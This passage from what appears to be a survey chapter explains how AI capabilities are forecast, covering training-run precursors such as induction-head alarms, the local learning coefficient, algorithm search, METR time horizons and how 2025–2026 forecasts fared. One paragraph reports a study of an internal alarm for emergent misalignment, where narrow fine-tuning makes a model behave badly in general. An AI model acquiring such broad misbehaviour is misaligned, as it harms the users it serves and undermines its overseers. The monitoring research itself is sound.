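Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such combinations more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, giving each a meaningless name so that the model couldn't know it from pretraining. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to do this for pairs it had not practised, and made progress on longer chains than it had seen in training. The skill of combining functions also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the text of correct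 solutions to the same problems did not have these effects.

These results can be reconciled. Suppose a solution has five steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. The model then gets the whole solution right about once in 100,000 attempts, and a test with 1,024 attempts has only about a 1% chance of finding it. The model appears to lack the ability, although it can sometimes do every step. If the reward gives credit for individual steps, training can improve each one and combine them into a full solution. Whether the result is a new algorithm or an arrangement of old ones is partly a matter of definition. If only reliable success counts as a capability, reinforcement learning creates one whenever it raises a success rate from 1% to 90%, even if the pretrained model already had the method.

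When reinforcement learning mainly draws out methods a pretrained model already has, developers can forecast which abilities further training could make reliable by sampling the model many times and looking for rare successes. To have a 95% chance of seeing an ability that works once in 10,000 attempts, they need about 30,000 attempts per problem. That takes a lot of compute but is feasible for short tasks that can be checked automatically, and much less practical when one attempt takes a day.

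When reinforcement learning builds new combinations of skills, a model's failure in all those attempts is no longer good evidence that it will continue to lack the ability. The success rate may stay near zero for most of a run, as it did for Sun's puzzles, and a curve fitted to that stretch contains almost no information about the later rise. A forecaster could list the model's skills and ask which combinations its training tasks reward. But a hundred skills can form 10,000 ordered pairs and a million chains of three, if skills can repeat, so the forecaster needs the list of training tasks to narrow the search. Companies seldom publish that list, so outside forecasters are in a much weaker position than the developers.

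## Forecasting the onset of an ability from signals inside a training run

Scores that stay near zero don't show whether they will rise later, but anyone with access to the network during training can also look inside it for a precursor, an internal structure that forms before an ability and that the ability depends on. To be useful for forecasting, a precursor has to form early enough to give warning, and it should seldom form when the ability doesn't follow.

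### Progress measures

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly before an ability appears and has a causal connection to it. Nanda and colleagues built two from the trigonometric circuit that their network used for addition modulo 113. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output that belong to the network's five main frequencies and measured the loss. For the excluded loss, they deleted those five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, so the deletion does little harm at first, but it does more as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

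Between about steps 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, while the ordinary loss on unseen sums stayed flat. These changes began thousands of steps before accuracy jumped, but nobody could have used them as a warning during the run, because both measures require the five frequencies, which vary with the seed and which the team read from the finished network. The team also measured how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance. This measure rose sharply only after step 9,400, at about the time accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come.

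The warning is much shorter on other tasks. Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to decide whether two numbers are both even or both odd in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. The restricted loss started to fall only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the ordinary test loss, although the network in their example run took about 9,600 epochs to learn the task. The movement of the weights, which had tracked progress on sparse parity, levelled off early on this task.

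Lin and Wang found a change before the jump in test accuracy by disturbing the run. They restarted it from many saved points, briefly raised or lowered the weight decay each time, and let training continue. Disturbances in the first half of the plateau brought the jump forward or delayed it with no clear pattern. After about epoch 5,000, stronger weight decay consistently brought it forward and weaker weight decay delayed it, though test accuracy was still at chance. Mapping this for a single run took 3,310 extra branches of training. The effect of each disturbance became known only when its branch learned the task, so the method helps explain the plateau but can't forecast when it will end.

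### The local learning coefficient

Unlike such progress measures, the local learning coefficient requires no knowledge of the solution. It measures how tightly the data constrain the network's weights near their current values, and it is low if many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged.

Formally, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

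V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. Take a network with only two weights, u and v, measured from their best values. If the loss rises as u² + v², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss rises as (u + v)², an increase in u can cancel a decrease in v, and the settings form a strip whose width shrinks as the square root of ε, so λ = 1/2. Dividing ε by four divides the area of the disc by four but only halves the strip. The second network has two weights but behaves as if it had one.

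Researchers can't measure such a volume directly for millions of weights. Instead, they repeatedly change the weights at random, staying near the trained values and favouring low loss, and record the average rise in loss.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for what had changed in each stage:

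| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to learn from its input |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The team used the coefficient to detect changes that are not visible in the loss curve, without needing to know any circuit in advance. But they identified each boundary between stages from the completed curve, and they had to work out separately what each stage meant. The coefficient fell during the third stage, which normally indicates a simpler network, and they could not fully explain why.

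The coefficient is even harder to interpret in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the geometry of the loss with a known circuit at all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with a billion weights. They first used interventions to identify 26 parts of the network that help it match brackets. Then they checked whether the loss became steeper around a part's weights when that part became more important to the answer. Over all 144 parts of the network, the typical correlation between the two changes was 0.51. It was still 0.50 when they replaced each part's importance with the median for all the parts, so the steepness mostly followed a trend in the whole model and was little help in identifying which part was forming. Ji and colleagues also found that the standard way of estimating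 the coefficient moves each weight by several times its own size, far enough to change the model's predictions.

The order of the stages in Hoogland's model is more useful for forecasting than the coefficient. Previous-token heads came before induction heads, as expected, because an induction head uses the output of previous-token heads.

### Thirty runs that differ only in seed

An internal signal can follow an ability closely and still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an internal alarm for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In the 24 runs where the model became dangerous and the alarm went off, the alarm went off before the model became dangerous in 4, at the same step in 16, and after it in 4.

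Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, judged signals by how early they come, how often they are wrong, and whether their stated uncertainty is accurate. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Induction counted as present once a model predicted repeated text better by at least 2 nats per token at two consecutive evaluations. A gain of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

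The alarm went off when a head in the first layer passed a low threshold for attention to the previous token. Howe compared it with a threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight to do as well as possible:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the onset of induction | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both signals put the runs in almost the right order. But the loss crossed its threshold when induction was already appearing, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake, because a signal that only detects an event as it happens can get a perfect score.

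The models got slightly better at copying before the jump, but the timing of this improvement, unlike the internal signal, did not help predict when the jump would happen (the correlation was −0.03).

### False alarms and calibrated intervals

A rule that raised an alarm in every run would never miss an ability, so a test also needs runs in which the ability can't appear. Howe made 15 such runs. Ten used the same language without any repeated passages, which left nothing for induction to improve. The other five used a network with one layer, which can't form the circuit. The rule raised no alarm in any of the 15. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the ten runs without repetition and cause false alarms, but that language rewarded only attention to the current token.

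To estimate the forecast's uncertainty, Howe measured the delay between alarm and induction in 15 of the 30 runs and chose a range of delays that should cover 90% of new runs. This method, conformal calibration, doesn't require the delays to follow any particular distribution. The interval was 300 steps wide. If the alarm goes off at step 5,400, for instance, the forecast is that induction will appear between steps 6,225 and 6,525. In all 15 remaining runs, induction appeared within the forecast interval. This supports the 90% figure and rules out a true coverage much below 82%, but 15 runs are too few to establish 90%.

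Howe then fixed the rule, published it and applied it once to new runs. In one of these blind tests, the networks were wider and the text was less repetitive, and all ten runs fell inside their intervals. Another used a new language of the same kind, and nine of the ten runs fell inside theirs. There were no false alarms in the six blocked runs that accompanied these tests.

### A language that triggers false alarms

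The alarm had worked partly because, in the first language, attending to the previous token was useful only for induction. Howe next designed a language in which the next token depends on both the current and previous tokens, so previous-token heads are useful whether or not induction is possible. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs on this language, between steps 650 and 4,400, but none of them developed induction.

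Howe fixed this by raising the alarm only if a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying were both present at the same evaluation, a combination specified before the test. The combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten ordinary runs, it ranked the onset times perfectly and gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning. Across all the experiments, it gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

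A precursor is therefore evidence for an ability only to the extent that it serves no other purpose in the network. Howe designed the language, and so knew what else would make a previous-token head useful. In a network trained on ordinary text, a precursor may serve many purposes, and a forecaster would have to find out which of them could cause it to form without the ability following.

The fixed delay of about 975 steps also turned out to be fragile. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came at 84% of the time to induction, so that

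onset ≈ 1.19 × time of the alarm

Howe published a range of 1.11 to 1.36 for this factor and tested it on five runs with a new learning rate. All five factors fell within the range, but it gives a much wider interval than the original. For an alarm at step 5,400, the interval runs from step 5,994 to step 7,344, which is 1,350 steps instead of 300. The five factors ran only from 1.16 to 1.23, so a narrower range might also have worked. Nobody knows why the fraction is 84% or whether it would be the same for another ability.

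### Forecasting the date from the configuration

A developer can also estimate when induction heads will form before the run begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of passages per training step (B) and the number of tokens per passage (C), and fitted the formula

steps until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

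With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the number of passages cuts the steps by 23%, and doubling their length cuts them by 35%. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed onsets, measured in training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Repeating six configurations with two more seeds changed little.

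Correlation over such a wide range can hide sizeable errors in single cases. The Pythia models trained on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step, and for those settings the formula predicts that induction will appear at about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe examined five Pythia models and found no induction at 1.07 billion tokens but clear induction at 2.1 billion, so it appeared at least 30% later than predicted.

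Aoyama and colleagues also investigated whether induction heads form at all. They trained 60 models on text in which they varied how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it as before. The second frequency mattered more. By their fitted boundary, if 10% of tokens are repeats, the same token has to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form, but if 90% are repeats, 16% is enough. A forecaster could measure both frequencies in a collection of text without training a model.

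Since the formula uses only the configuration, it predicts the same onset step for every seed. For Howe's 30 runs, a single prediction of step 6,525, the midpoint of their range, would have been a reasonable forecast, at most 875 steps from the true onset of any run. Using the precursor narrowed the window from 1,750 steps to 300, but only after most of the time to induction had passed, so the configuration is more useful for planning a run and the precursor for monitoring it.

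Existing public models can't easily show how much the precursor would add to a forecast in realistic training. All five Pythia models that Howe examined share a configuration and acquired induction at the same checkpoint. Baherwani's group had ten seeds for each size of Pythia, but the checkpoints saved around the time of the change are at steps 512 and 1,000, probably too far apart to separate the seeds. Public models do show the precursor appearing before induction, since Pythia after 1.07 billion training tokens and OLMo 2 after 1 billion both had a previous-token head but no induction.

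### The order in which models acquire skills

Induction is one early ability. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for regularities across many abilities. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as translating a word and then writing it in capital letters. They tested checkpoints of open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

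Abilities emerged in a similar order across models, even when their training text differed. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and working out simple pronouns came early, followed by changing case, changing word forms and translating. Multi-step arithmetic and other hard tasks came late. The composite task came no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in 3.

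This gives forecasters some help from behaviour alone. If a model can translate but can't yet do multi-step arithmetic, they know that arithmetic is likely to come next. But the regularity depends on how they define the date a skill arrives. The average correlation fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues instead used the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They attribute this to weak models, which can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so the study couldn't order skills that form close together. It also counted every task a model never learned as arriving last, which may account for part of the agreement.

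Liu and colleagues then used the models' internal activity to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change over training. For each task, they averaged the activity at the point where the model begins a correct answer. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves. They predicted the curve for a left-out task by combining the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose average activity was most similar. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, where 1 means that the predicted and true curves rise and fall together exactly.

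This R² is a squared correlation, so it can be high even when predictions are consistently too high or too low. For the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights, using only simple tasks to predict composite ones raised R² from 0.84 to 0.86 but increased the average error in predicted accuracy from 10 percentage points to 24. Predicting the level of accuracy correctly evidently required curves for other composite tasks.

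The method also doesn't forecast later performance. The estimate for a given step uses the other tasks' scores at that same step, and the internal averages come only from questions the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task some of the time. The method could spare a developer from testing every skill at every checkpoint. Forecasting would require evidence that activity at an early checkpoint predicts accuracy at later ones.

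### Abilities with no known precursor

Howe's forecasts were possible because earlier research had explained induction heads and identified what they depend on. For most abilities that developers worry about, such as finding security flaws or deceiving a user, nobody knows the circuit or its precursor. The forecasts also cover only one ability in two-layer networks, which Howe trained on a single consumer graphics card.

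A signal that required no knowledge of the mechanism would avoid this problem. Howe tried one based on general statistical properties of the network in a separate set of 466 grokking runs. It at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms when Howe tested it on new runs under rules fixed in advance. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training method in some runs, rather than the approach of the ability. Another forecast, based on the overall size of the weights, worked well in ordinary runs, but its median warning fell to zero when the training method changed.

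The rule would be harder to apply to a frontier model, because Howe calibrated it on 15 runs and checked it on blocked ones, whereas a developer trains a frontier model once. Howe suggests creating blocked runs by removing the relevant training signal from some runs. This would be feasible for small models, but the calibration would then have to carry over to a much larger network. The warning could also be short. If the 84% figure applied to an ability that appeared on day 60 of a run, the alarm would come around day 51. Nine days might be enough to prepare extra tests or pause training, but most of the computation needed to reach the ability would already be done.

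A forecaster can't watch a circuit or test for the onset of an ability that nobody has thought of, and can't build a blocked run without knowing what to block. A general measure such as the local learning coefficient might still show that something in the network is changing. Someone would then have to find out what had changed, as Hoogland's group did for each stage in the training of a model with 3 million weights.

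## Forecasting progress while new algorithms and architectures are being discovered

Howe's warning rule for induction heads became inaccurate when the learning rate changed. Forecasts that extend a curve from smaller models have the same weakness, because they depend on the next model using the same recipe. But developers keep changing their recipes as researchers invent better architectures and learning rules. Some researchers now use programs to search for new ones.

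### Searching for blueprints and learning rules

A search program proposes a candidate architecture or learning rule, trains a network with it, scores the result, and uses the score to decide what to propose next. People still choose what kinds of candidates the program may propose and how it scores them.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le had one network write descriptions of image classifiers. A program trained each classifier, and reinforcement learning made the first network more likely to write descriptions that had led to high accuracy. The search tested 12,800 architectures on 800 GPUs.

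*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for whole learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program made of basic mathematical operations, with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. The candidates started out empty. The search repeatedly took a few at random, copied the best with a small change, and discarded the oldest candidate in the population. On small image tasks, it eventually rediscovered gradient descent and two-layer neural networks. Most random changes to a program make it useless, so this kind of search needs a huge number of trials that each take little compute.

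### A learning rule for playing games

People wrote the simple reinforcement learning rule described earlier, which makes an attempt more likely if its reward was above average. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a neural network learn a rule instead.

Their system has two kinds of network. An agent looks at a game and outputs its policy π, which gives the probability of each action. It also outputs two lists of numbers, y and z, to which the designers gave no meaning. The second kind, the rule network, reads a stretch of the agent's experience, including its outputs and rewards, and produces a target for each output. The agent then adjusts its weights to reduce

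D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + a further term

where the hats mark the targets and D measures how far an output is from its target. The further term trains the agent to predict two familiar quantities, the future reward from each action and its own next policy.

The rule network has to learn which targets help. Write φ for its weights and θ for the agent's. Changing φ changes the agent's updates, and so the θ that it ends up with and its average reward J. By the chain rule,

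effect of φ on J = (effect of φ on θ) × (effect of θ on J)

A much simplified example is an agent with a single weight, θ, that starts at 0, and a rule that adds φ to θ at each update. The agent's reward is −(θ − 3)², so the best weight is 3. If φ = 1, θ is 2 after two updates. A small increase in φ raises θ by twice as much, and at θ = 2 the reward rises at a rate of 2 per unit of θ. The effect of φ on the reward is 2 × 2 = 4, so training should increase φ. Oh and colleagues did the same calculation over 20 updates at a time, for many agents at once. They regularly restarted agents from scratch so that the rule would work at every stage of learning.

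Researchers trained one version of the rule on 57 Atari games. It did better on those games than any earlier rule, including the ones behind DeepMind's own best agents. It also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games it had not been trained on. The search used about as much gameplay as three ordinary experiments on the Atari games. It was far more efficient than AutoML-Zero's trial and error because it used the gradient to work out how to improve the rule.

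When the team examined the agents, they found that the numbers without a preset meaning carried information about upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the policy would soon be, although nobody had asked for either. A forecaster could have predicted part of the outcome, since rules trained on more games and more varied ones worked better. A rule trained on simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari. But a forecaster can use this trend to predict only how well the next rule will work, not how it will work, much as one can use a scaling law to predict a model's loss but not its specific abilities.

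### Language models that propose the changes

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses large language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as examples. Language models are trained on a great deal of code, so their changes are much more likely to work than random ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also made one computation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. That computation had therefore taken only about 5% of the training time, so speeding up one component a lot may speed up the whole system only a little.

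Later work applied the method to learning rules. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite two families of algorithms for games with several players. One of the new algorithms adjusts how quickly it discounts old experience based on how unstable learning has been. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) continues to train the language model on its own attempts while it works on a single problem. The model's proposals can then improve during the search, which makes the result harder to predict from the model's earlier performance.

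### What a short trial reveals

Architecture searches take a lot of computation, so researchers try to predict how well a candidate architecture will score without fully training it. White, Zela and colleagues (2021) compared 31 such predictors in *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* Some extend the candidate's learning curve from the first part of its training. Others learn from already trained architectures, or take a quick measurement of the untrained network. The best choice depends on how much computation is available, and combinations can beat any single predictor. All of these methods compare candidates within a predefined set. They can't predict what a search would find if a new kind of operation were added to that set.

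Picking the best of many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose the true quality of 1,000 candidates has a standard deviation of 1, and a short trial adds random error with the same standard deviation. The highest score will be about 4.6 above average, but that candidate's true quality will be only about 2.3 above average. A developer who forecasts from the winning score will predict too high, even if the full system is no larger than the one in the trial.

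Gains can also change with scale. Suppose two learning methods have avoidable losses that fall as C^−α and C^−α′, where C is the computing power, and that the two are equally good at C₀. The old method then needs

(C/C₀)^(α′/α − 1)

times as much computation as the new one to reach the same loss. If α′ is 20% larger than α, the new method is 2.5 times as efficient at 100 times C₀ and ten times as efficient at 100,000 times C₀. At a hundredth of C₀ it needs 2.5 times as much computation as the old one, so a developer testing it at that size would throw it away.

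Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small networks, they could account for less than a factor of ten of that gain. Most of the rest came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with computing power. The benefits of many other innovations changed little with scale, so small experiments can predict the value of some discoveries well and others very poorly.

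Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how algorithms that help more at larger scales can distort estimates of progress. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025, then one with 3 × 10^25 operations and better algorithms in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tried them at the 2025 scale, it might find they were only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the real difference is probably small when companies measure progress every few months.

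The choice of figure matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over the research. Many of these use the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If r is high enough, each improvement speeds up research more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find, so progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. The smaller efficiency gain is the right one to use when chips are fixed, because a company can't train at a larger scale to get more out of a new algorithm.

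### How much progress comes from algorithms?

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need a measure of capability that works for both old and new models. Developers keep replacing tests as models approach perfect scores, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models and tests on one scale. If some models have been given both of two tests, their scores show how much harder one test is than the other. Researchers can then compare models that were never given the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one such scale.

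Ho's group compared the results with the computation used for training and found that each year developers need about a sixth as much computation to reach a given capability, according to Epoch AI's article of the same name. Estimates vary widely with the choice of models. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the yearly factor at about 60 for developers catching up with an existing leading model. A reader objected that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had probably used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. The next model to reach the same level would then look like a great advance even if it used familiar methods.

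Kaplan, who works at Anthropic and has better data than outsiders, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, and outsiders have typically overestimated the amount. If they overestimated it by more for newer models than for older ones, their estimates of algorithmic progress are too low. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test ideas, so a shortage of chips could slow discovery as well as training.

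### Extending a trend through time

A forecaster who doesn't know which algorithm or architecture will come next can still plot capability against time and extend the trend. This avoids having to predict any particular discovery, but it assumes that discoveries will keep coming at the same rate.

Suppose that each year developers use four times as much computation and their algorithms become six times as efficient. The combined effect is equivalent to using 24 times as much computation. If algorithms began to improve 36-fold a year, the combined effect would be equivalent to 144 times as much. Capability usually rises with the logarithm of computation, so it would grow 1.56 times as fast as before. A line fitted to the earlier years would miss the change because it reflects only the combined growth, not the part that comes from algorithms.

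The best-known trend of this kind uses the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks, then records which tasks each model completes. A model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is approximately

1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

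where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, and it may need only a few minutes.

In 2025 METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) recount. After METR updated its tests, the estimated doubling time for recent models fell to about 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours at the slower rate and about 54 hours at the faster one.

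The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best programmers, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check this.

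A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean constant progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that is improving steadily will seem to speed up as it passes through the easy range and slow down afterwards.

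Other measures also show that the pace changed around 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April of that year, and growth in METR's horizons by 40% in October. Developers started to train models to reason at length at roughly the same time. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three out of four measures sped up. The exception comes from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A new training method can therefore change the trend on some tests but not others.

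### How forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 turned out

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the best time horizon at the end of the year. The best model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for some recent acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reviewed the prediction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

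That median corresponds to a doubling every 5.3 months, which falls between the older and newer trends. Continuing the 3.5-month trend would have given 54 hours, well above Cotra's 80th percentile. So most of the error came from the choice between two trends already visible in the data.

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. From there, the longest horizon would reach 32 hours by December even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, and 87 hours at the newer pace. Cotra concluded that 24 hours by December was no longer very plausible and guessed more than 100.

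The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was 5.3 hours, the old pace would reach only 14 hours by December, and the January forecast could still have been right. Cotra had other reasons for the revision. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

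The tests were running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that new models' abilities had become harder to measure. Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain meaningful for very long tasks. Several programmers can't usefully share the repair of one small bug, but they can often divide up a month's work. If AI systems can divide up projects well enough, a model with a horizon of 80 hours might make progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it.

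Some forecasters expected progress to slow down. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the period of fastest growth had already passed, though their main aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so data up to a given date often can't rule out either shape.

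Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd also scored his own forecasts:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result |
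|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| The same | 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On course in October; passed 3 hours, the usual forecast, in April |

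Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the two trends, as Cotra did later. He also extended low scores by adding when he should have multiplied. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, adding another two points gives 6% the next year, but steady progress on a logarithmic scale gives 8%, then 16% the year after. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then improved.

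The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be quite different from having new ideas. He could not have measured that difference from a trend line on a test of known problems.

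These results are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Most of the questions depend on the same rate of progress, so one unexpected acceleration could make nearly all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. Models' abilities had evidently grown faster than their use in the economy.

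### The change in OpenAI's loss trend

Pretraining loss, which measures only part of a model's capability, also began falling faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain, working with Cunningham at METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year, and the second, which starts in February 2026, falls by about 0.156 a year. Over nine months, loss would fall by less than 0.02 on the old trend and by about 0.12 on the new one. Depending on how METR fits the lines, the decline became four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

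The break would mean little if Toby Ord's worry about a measurement artefact is justified. One possible source is the change of tokens, which Don't Worry About the Vase places between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokens cover more text on average, so each one is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the switch would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the first line too flat. It would not explain why the loss fell so fast two years later. The small amount of test data is a more general worry, since a few files that suit the newer models could noticeably change the average.

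If the change is real, it may be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that it coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research arriving together. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply all the accumulated improvements at once and train larger models with the computing power that had since become available. If this explanation is right, neither line is a good basis for forecasts. The average rate over the three years before the change and the nine months after it is about 0.05 a year, more than twice the old rate but only a third of the new one.

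The capability indexes of Epoch AI and METR show no break at the same time. METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. A model's score depends on how good its pretraining was and on how well it uses a long output, for instance to reason step by step. OpenAI's models may have improved for some years mainly in their use of long outputs and then mainly in pretraining, so their scores rose steadily throughout. This is only a hypothesis, but it shows how capability can keep rising smoothly while the discoveries behind it change.

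Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear because it had been falling more steadily before.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

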